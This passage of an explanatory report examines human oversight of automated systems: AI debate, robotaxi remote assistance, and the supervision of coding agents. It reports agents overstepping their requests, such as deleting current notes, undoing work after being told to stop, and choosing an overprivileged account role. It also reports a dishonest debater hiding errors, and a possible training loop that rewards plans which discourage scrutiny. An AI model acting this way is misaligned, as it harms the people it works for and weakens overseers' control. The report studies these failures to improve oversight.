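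Ought moved on to software for reading research papers. In 2023 it reported that it had raised accuracy by dividing questions about papers into steps, finding the step that failed and improving it. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent. The method relied on the person making the improvements being able to see every step of the process.

In late 2025 researchers at Cognizant's AI laboratory took the division of labour close to its limit. Their system solved, without error, a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the system chose each move by a vote among separate calls to a language model. The puzzle suits this approach unusually well because, unlike a leaking cooling loop, it has a known strategy, rules that never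 change, and a current state that a short description can fully capture.

Another method, AI debate, replaces the set of small questions with two systems that argue for different answers and point out each other's errors to a human judge who cannot see all the evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. On this task, at least, people could judge well while seeing only the passages the debaters chose to quote.

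In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano found a serious weakness in debate while running debates between people on physics problems. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater could not locate the mistake in it. A judge who examined any single step would probably find nothing wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules for debate that avoid this problem under certain mathematical assumptions, but it remains uncertain how often real arguments meet them.

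In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead AI agent assigns parts of a question to several helper agents. The system did much better than a single agent on the company's own tests, but in early versions the lead agent gave short, vague instructions, and some helpers repeated each other's searches while leaving gaps elsewhere. The developers then had the lead agent give each helper an objective, a description of the output it should return and clear limits to its task. The helpers did not need all the information the lead agent had, but they worked better when they were given the purpose and limits of their tasks.

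## Remote assistants for driverless cars, who answer one question at a time

Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents, whose work resembles factored cognition because each answers a small question without following the whole journey. When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a question to an agent in an office that may be thousands of miles away. The agent answers within seconds and then takes a question from another car.

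Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, also employs remote helpers. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares them with the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former navy pilot, rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight's progress, weather and mechanical condition from start to finish, whereas a Waymo agent does not watch any car continuously.

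### A question, an answer and back to the pool

McNamara described the arrangement in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system passes it to an available agent certified for that kind of request, who reviews it and replies. The exchange takes seconds on average. Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own driving decisions, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers. The car's software can use or reject any answer it receives. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next request.

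*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard engineering definition, which limits remote assistance to situations that the automated system "cannot manage". Waymo's cars, however, may also send a request as an extra precaution when they could confidently proceed without help.

Requests range from simple checks, such as whether a car is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

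In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for just over 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Roughly half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo does not disclose how often its cars ask for help, but they were making 400,000 paid trips a week. If every trip produced one request:

requests per agent per hour = 400,000 trips ÷ 168 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 34

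A person could probably manage a short question every two minutes, provided the questions arrived at a steady rate.

Waymo's agents attend lectures on what the driving software can do, watch experienced colleagues, practise on recordings of real events and learn the local rules of the road. They must pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification until they have retrained. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the training programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's code of practice.

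Waymo judges agents on correctness and handling time. These measures conflict when a picture is unclear, because taking a second look makes an agent more accurate but slower.

This arrangement spares agents the long periods of monitoring and sudden takeovers that worried Bainbridge. But an agent begins each request knowing nothing about what happened before it, and has only seconds to understand the scene.

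### Tesla's operators can also drive

Tesla gives its remote operators more power. In its reply to Markey, the company said its operators normally respond to requests, as Waymo's agents do, and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. But they may also change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and restart its systems. As a last resort they can drive it, but they can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and its software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says remote driving lets it move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it.

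Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by how the person and the vehicle interact, rather than by the equipment the person uses. By that definition, Tesla's operators do both jobs, and remote driving requires more of them. A remote driver has to judge gaps from a slightly delayed picture and know how the car responds to its controls, so Tesla trains its operators behind the wheel as well as in a classroom. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of Tesla's crash reports to the federal regulator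 concerned a "remote operator collision". A single report can't show whether remote driving is more dangerous than leaving a car in the road until help comes.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus heading west had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped in this situation.

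NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed in the lane to the car's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

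The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". It also has not published what the agent could see, how long the agent took, or why the car's software accepted the answer. When the inquiry began, Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. It had not appeared by early December 2026.

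Several explanations fit the known facts. Vehicles passing between the Waymo car and the bus may have hidden the stop arms. The agent may have looked at a still picture taken between flashes, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. An ordinary transmission delay is less likely, because pictures normally reach Waymo's American offices in about 150 milliseconds and the bus had been signalling for longer than that.

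Although the prompt asked for a fact, the answer in effect gave the car permission to drive past children. An agent who knew this would have had a reason to treat the two possible mistakes differently. A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "No" could have killed someone. Suppose an agent considers a wrong "No" 999 times as bad as a wrong "Yes". "No" is then the better answer only if:

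chance that the signals are active < 1 ÷ (1 + 999) = 0.1%

An agent who only tries to be right as often as possible would answer "No" whenever the chance was below 50 per cent. Waymo may well teach its agents to be cautious about school buses, but the prompt did not show what the car would do with the answer. Two other companies told Markey that their staff get this information. At Motional, a car that asks for help sends a proposed plan for the agent to approve, and Zoox's software shows its staff what the car intends to do.

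Waymo could also reduce the risk without teaching agents anything new. It could keep a car stopped whenever the car's sensors detect a school bus that may be loading, or require a second agent to agree before the car moves. Both remedies would leave some cars waiting behind parked buses.

### What people notice through a camera

There is little research on how well remote staff understand what they see. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argued that situation awareness differs significantly between drivers and remote operators, who have to understand the scene from video. They wanted the industry's standard categories of automated driving to include remote operators, so that regulators could set rules for their training and equipment.

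*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) reports a small later experiment by the same team. Ten people watched eight videos of driving on motorways, A-roads, rural roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next, which are the second and third levels of situation awareness. The researchers asked open questions, instead of the fixed ones in Endsley's freezing method, to find out what people noticed without a prompt.

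An agent who can answer only "Yes" or "No" can't mention a child stepping off the kerb. An open question might bring out such details, but would take longer to answer. The study can't show whether open questions would also prevent mistakes, because it had ten people watch recordings and the researchers were trying to catalogue what people notice, not to test a way of working.

### The other school-bus violations

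Waymo's trouble with school buses began months before the agent's answer. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply. Waymo declined to stop operating at those times but agreed to a software recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

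Waymo explained the fault in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company programs its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. A software version that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and knew of no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December.

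Austin reported five more violations after the update, according to Axios, and the NTSB is examining incidents on 14 January and 25 March 2026 as well as the one on East Oltorf Street. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo told St-Pierre that it had received no school-bus citation since March (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

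The published evidence implicates a remote agent only on 12 January. Waymo's explanation of the earlier violations mentions only software, and NHTSA is still investigating the later ones. If agents contributed to any of those, changing how the cars treat priority vehicles would not have solved the problem.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars could handle this because their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution from the early days of Waymo's service. So many requests arrived together that a backlog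 formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the agency may have counted some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

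Some invented figures show how this can happen even if every agent does the job well. Suppose 70 agents take 20 seconds over each request, so that together they can answer 210 a minute. When 150 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. Then the lights go out and the number rises to 300:

growth of the backlog = 300 − 210 = 90 requests a minute

After ten minutes, 900 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. The real delay could grow faster, because a car stopped at a junction holds up the cars behind it, and they may also ask for help.

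Each request was reasonable, since a car has good reason to check at a junction where the traffic signals are out. The requests became a problem because they shared a cause and so arrived together. Waymo plans its staffing from expected mileage and the usual number of requests in each city at each time of day, which works when cars get into difficulty separately. A failure table could also overlook simultaneous failures, giving a sound response to one dark signal but none to hundreds at once.

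An agent who answered every question correctly that day would still have seen just one junction at a time. Only someone watching the whole queue could see that hundreds of cars were sending the same question and that one answer might work for all of them.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suspected a problem of this kind before Waymo explained the delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wrote that the industry lacks good ways to rank, assign and reassign requests when there are too many for its staff. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another in pictures of the jams. Clearing such a jam may require freeing the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company that handles each car independently. Smith labelled this as speculation and said that the wireless network might have failed instead, or the cars might have rejected everything the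 agents suggested. Waymo's later account confirms the backlog but doesn't rule out that the cars also rejected some advice.

Waymo eventually managed the cars as a fleet. It suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began giving every car information about regional power cuts, so cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had introduced a triage system to deal with the most urgent problems first. It had also given more training to the people who answer its emergency hotline. It declined to tell the city how many cars it had for each remote agent, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

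Zoox described another safeguard in its letter to Markey, one that an agent working through a queue cannot apply. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of robotaxis available to passengers when there are too many requests.

### Waymo's defence and Markey's findings

Waymo's defence, summarised in the title of its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), is that the car does the driving, so a slow or mistaken agent should not be able to cause a crash. As an example, Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

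Over their first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the whole operation, including any mistakes by remote agents. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said its cars are also safer than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, so human drivers break this law too. But crash statistics don't include a delayed ambulance or an illegal pass that hits nobody.

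The car's ability to reject advice helps most when the advice conflicts with something the car has detected, such as the cyclist. It gives less protection when the car asks because its software can't answer the question. In Austin, the car stopped correctly but moved off after the agent gave the wrong answer.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) makes a similar criticism. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and it cites the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. It also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. The agent worked in Michigan, so the question is fairer about Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who need only a local licence.

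The senator's concern about transmission delays is weaker, because an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when an answer takes several seconds. Companies reported average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. His staff cite research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but they acknowledge that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

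Markey's most important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. That may be true, but without the number nobody outside the company can work out whether 70 people could cope with another blackout. In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and said he was working on a law that would set standards for remote staff and require companies to report on their work.

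By November 2026 Waymo owned about 4,000 cars, judging by St-Pierre's report that the 2,895 in NHTSA's query were nearly three-quarters of the total. The company expects better software to keep reducing requests per mile, so on an ordinary day it may not need many more agents. In a blackout, however, the number of requests also depends on how many cars are in the city.

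## People supervising coding agents: permissions, surprises and lost understanding

Like a Waymo car, a coding agent stops to ask a person short questions, most often whether it may run a particular command. That person is better placed to answer than a remote assistance agent, because they chose the task, can review the whole session and are usually responsible for the result. But people approve nearly every request, often misjudge what their controls cover, and may not understand the resulting code.

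### From a request to a changed file

Suppose a programmer at the hospital asks an agent to free some space on the disk that holds the patient records. The agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it. The model receives the request, along with any standing instructions for the project, and then works in a loop:

1. The model reads files and proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command.
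2. The surrounding software compares the action with the permission settings, which may allow it, block it or make the agent ask the programmer.
3. If nothing blocks the action, the computer carries it out.
4. The model receives the result and proposes another action, until it reports that the job is done.

The programmer can then run automated tests and read the diff, a display of the lines the agent added and removed. Most projects keep their history in Git, a version-control system. A commit saves a change to that history, and a push copies it to a shared server, where colleagues may review it before merging it into the main code. Git can restore only the files it tracks, so it can't recover untracked patient records that the agent deletes from the disk.

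For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits beforehand, agreed on a plan with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

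The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the amount of code to supervise has grown greatly since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By October 2026 the share was 90 per cent, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which took the figure from the company's filing to go public. Anthropic also reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so for many of them supervising an agent is now about half the job.

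### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them.

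A high approval rate for commands doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve those 97. Comparing this rate with the approval rate for plans is more informative, although people may also reject a plan because they have thought of something they would like better. A plan describes what the agent is trying to achieve, so people can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt shows one command, often one of dozens, and the reviewer has to remember or guess its purpose.

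By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allow far more than they seem to. For example, a rule may allow only one programming language, but a program in that language can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

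To find out what people catch when they do get a prompt, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. An automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have made little difference:

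caught by at least one = 937 + 6 = 943 out of 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a real database might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. That decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why they missed five out of six dangerous commands when they had only just started. Either they weren't reading the prompts or they didn't recognise the danger, and the experiment doesn't show which.

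Experienced users supervise differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's products. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual, which would be a sensible use of limited attention. But users who have turned off the approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a step that they could otherwise have refused at the prompt. Their higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that they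 catch more mistakes.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for most subscribers. The check allows routine actions and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In a sample of real sessions flagged by the company's safety systems, a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

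If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for permission. The prompts then return when something unusual is happening, and the person may not have read one for weeks. Bainbridge described the same arrangement in process plants.

### What people thought their controls covered

A person who reads every prompt can still be wrong about what the rest of the permission system does. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) examined such mistakes in problem reports about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which users had posted on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Yan used a script to rank 1,161 reports by likely relevance, screened 106, and reconstructed 30 episodes in which an agent crossed a boundary that its user had relied on, or in which an attempt to stop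 the agent or recover failed.

Yan calls the difference between what the person relied on and what the software enforced a gap, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of gap | Meaning | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken hard control | The person understood an enforced control correctly, but it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but the agent still deleted a branch (a separate line of work in Git) |
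| Unclear enforcement | The control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for sharing a screen silently turned off a user's project permissions for three days |
| Soft instruction treated as hard | The person relied on a written request as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
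| Unseen capability | The person did not know the agent could do something | 5 | A user's sign-in email address appeared in ten commits |

In one of the 17 cases of unclear enforcement, a Claude Code user saved safety rules in the folders they applied to. The product's documentation described this feature, so the user reasonably expected the rules to apply whenever the agent worked in those folders. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its dedicated reading tool. In this session the agent read and wrote files with ordinary typed commands, as instructed in its current mode, so it never received the rules.

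One of those commands put an invisible character into a document and corrupted it. The user committed and pushed the corrupted file, and the backups copied it. The user noticed days later, when Git stopped treating the document as text. Restoring the file from a backup brought the corruption back.

Every part of the software had worked as designed. The user knew that a feature was on but misunderstood what it did, which is the second kind of mode confusion found in cockpits. Reading the diff carefully might not have helped, because the character was invisible. The user needed to know which of the agent's actions the rules covered, but the screen didn't show this.

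The Gemini CLI user whose branch disappeared had not made that mistake. They had written the rules, checked that the product listed them as active, and understood what they were for. They could have done little more except test each rule, and they recovered the branch only because a server had a copy. Teaching users more about their tools would not help much in such cases, but only three of the 30 episodes were like this.

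In three episodes, hidden controls in the agent's software also blocked an action the user had clearly approved. Codex's desktop version showed one user that the agent had full access, but a policy saved elsewhere stopped it from deleting a few temporary files.

Stopping an agent did not always end the problem. One person typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its edits without checking whether that would also destroy unsaved work. People's interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. Afterwards, some users could not tell which version of their work was the real one. After two restarts, one user found that a finished conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a button marked "Continue". They did not press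 it because doing so might have repeated actions that had already taken effect.

In 16 of the 30 episodes, the person noticed the problem only after it had done damage, and nobody in any of the 30 noticed it before the action began. The second figure is less striking because Yan included only episodes in which something consequential had happened. A user who spotted a bad command and refused it would probably not be in the sample.

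The study can't show how often any of this happens. Yan chose well-documented cases, and several came from the same technical defect. One researcher classified all the cases, with an AI assistant proposing some of the categories, and a planned consistency check was not done. The evidence for most cases is the user's own account or someone else's reproduction of the problem. The reports are still good evidence that experienced people can misunderstand controls in these ways, because many included logs and settings that others could check.

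Yan draws three requirements for designers from the cases. An interface should show where a permission applies and which part of the agent enforces it. After a stop, it should show which actions finished and which did not. Before a recovery, it should show which version of the work the user will get back and what the agent will repeat. Such displays would address the misunderstandings directly, but nobody has yet tested whether people read them more carefully than they read permission prompts.

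### Learning less from finished work

Supervisors also need to judge the code itself. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how much programmers learn when an AI helps them write code. Their randomised experiment, part of a research programme at Anthropic, had 52 participants who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult an AI chat assistant that was able to write the full solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding faults.

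The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, but that difference could easily be chance. The largest gap in scores was on finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them what the errors meant.

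Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
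| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Participants who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

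The experiment measured how people learn something new, as the writer Tom Smykowski pointed out in comments reported by InfoQ (2026). It did not show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. The Decoder notes that the test lasted about an hour and used a chat assistant, and that agents, which require less from their users, might have a larger effect. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

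Other studies give a mixed picture. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 participants with AI scored 0.89 on average on a coding assessment, and 26 without it scored 0.69. But immediately afterwards, only 48 per cent of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, against 85 per cent of the others. Someone who can't remember any of their code will have trouble explaining it to a colleague, though recalling a line doesn't prove that they understand the program. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an experiment with beginners from after-school coding camps, found that those who had used an AI code generator did no worse when they later worked without one.

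*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined the records of 10,419 people who used Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Among newer users who went on to the ICPC, a university programming contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards signs of AI use tended to perform better without AI. Yao suggests that qualifying for the contest filters out people who use AI instead of practising and keeps those who use it to practise better. But the signs of AI use included fewer failed attempts, which a programmer would also show by simply improving.

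The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had noticed a loss of understanding in their own work. One described their grasp of an agent's code as "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change a font size. They coped by checking things that were easier to read than the code. Several reviewed the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some simply trusted code that used an unfamiliar language or library, where they were least able to spot a mistake.

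Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them had chosen to use agents heavily, so the interviews can't show how common these shortcuts are. They do explain how a conscientious person might approve code without understanding it.

### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. In its account, an agent can take too many possible actions for anyone to test them all beforehand, so somebody has to judge its behaviour while it runs. That person must follow a long, fast-moving record of plans, commands and results while doing their own work. Because the agent usually works without their help, they run into the out-of-the-loop problem and begin to approve its actions by habit.

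The paper goes beyond Bainbridge by suggesting that the machine may change in response. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than one that lists uncertainties. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour plans that discourage scrutiny, and later overseers will find even less to question.

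The mechanism is plausible, but the paper calls it a potential feedback loop and does not show it happening in a coding agent. The evidence for the first part of the argument is also indirect, because much of it comes from people using chatbots or earlier automation. Shen and Tamkin's experiment found that people learned less, not that they lost skills. The Polish colonoscopy study did find worse performance in experienced people, but it could not rule out other causes. The interviews with developers fit the argument well, but Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the interviews are not fully independent support.

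Not all oversight degrades the overseer. Reading an agent's code and asking why it works is a form of oversight, and the participants who did something similar with a chat assistant scored well on the quiz. The danger is in approving work without engaging with it, which is how people answer most permission prompts, judging by Anthropic's experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Developers could design interfaces that have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or that group related changes so that a reviewer can see their combined effect. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly work without AI, and ensure that the person who approves a change is not the one who benefits from it. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did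 with its dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that slow them down.

### What could replace reading every line

Programmers have long relied on compilers to translate their programs into instructions for the processor, and hardly anyone checks the output. One developer in the interviews thought the same could become true of code written by agents. If people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, developers could treat the code as "a complete black box" and let the agent rewrite it whenever the requirements changed.

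The comparison is only partly fair, because a compiler starts from a program with a precise meaning, while an agent starts from a request in ordinary language. The tests have to specify what the request leaves unclear, and they cover only what somebody thought to include. If the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat in them any misunderstanding it built into the code. Another developer in the interviews read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Both developers may be right about their own work. Several developers let agents run freely on prototypes, which nobody else relied on.

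Other safeguards limit the damage instead of trying to prove the code correct. A sandbox confines the agent to a closed part of the computer, so a bad command can't reach anything important. Anthropic considers this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the internet or other systems has to reach outside the sandbox. Reversible actions help if someone notices the mistake while a good copy still exists. The Gemini CLI user recovered the deleted branch from a server, but the Claude Code user's backups contained the same corruption as the original.

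The evidence is strongest for AI reviewers. Anthropic's check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and fatigue didn't affect it. An automated check can also catch problems that a person lacks the knowledge to spot. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, the agent chose a role that would have given complete control of the account. A person who didn't know what the role allowed would have seen only its name, but the automated check compared the role's permissions with the request and blocked the action.

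These results are strong evidence against asking people to approve every command. Mitchell and colleagues want more friction at important moments, while Anthropic has removed most of the prompts, but both treat human attention as scarce. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require human judgement, which brings the two positions closer. It is still disputed whether a person who sees only the important decisions will know enough to make them.

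In the hospital, suppose the agent proposes to delete a large folder called "old exports", which holds the only copy of some records that the hospital must keep for ten years. The tests would pass because no program uses the folder. A sandbox that lets the agent clear the disk would allow the deletion, and an AI reviewer would find that it matches the request. The programmer could understand the command perfectly and still approve it. To refuse, they would have to know what the folder is for and who depends on it, and skill at reading code would not give them that knowledge. They could give the AI reviewer a rule to protect the folder, but only if they already knew that it mattered.

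Supervisors can therefore leave much of the code unread, but some knowledge is much harder to delegate. They need to know what the software is for, which losses would be unacceptable, and what the agent can reach, including passwords and live data. They also need to know which of their limits are enforced by software and which are only requests to the model, what the tests leave out, and whether a clean copy exists somewhere the agent can't change. Much of this knowledge concerns the organisation and its equipment, so it changes more slowly than the code and an employer could teach it. Nobody seems to have tested whether supervisors who know these things catch more of an agent's mistakes.

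Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change to live systems could do serious harm. Someone who has let the automated check handle everything else will have little recent practice at this. An employer could test whether they are ready by planting a dangerous command among the real ones, provided that approving it does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment.

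## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to understand the system being overseen

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require organisations to put people in charge of overseeing high-risk AI systems and give those people the means to understand the systems. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027.

The Act divides legal duties between two organisations. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system. The overseer usually works for the deployer and has no personal duties under the Act, so it is the provider and deployer who must make it possible for the overseer to understand the system.

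High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess credit, help decide who gets public benefits, or keep products such as medical devices safe. Few of the machines in the earlier cases would qualify. The Act excludes military systems and does not list coding agents as high-risk. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own safety laws.

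### Article 14: five abilities

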